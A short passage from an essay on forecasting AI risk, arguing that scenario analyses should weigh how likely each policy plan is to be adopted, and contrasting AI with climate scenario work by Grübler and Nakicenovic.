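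The case for leaving out the probability that each plan is adopted is weaker for AI than for climate. Grübler and Nakicenovic could contrast unpredictable human choices with a physical system that scientists understand much better. In AI, the risk under a given plan also depends on human choices, such as how carefully a company's staff test a model, and on the behaviour of systems that nobody has built yet. The probability of adoption may even be easier to estimate well than that risk, because forecasters can at least learn from whether governments adopt the policies they were asked about.
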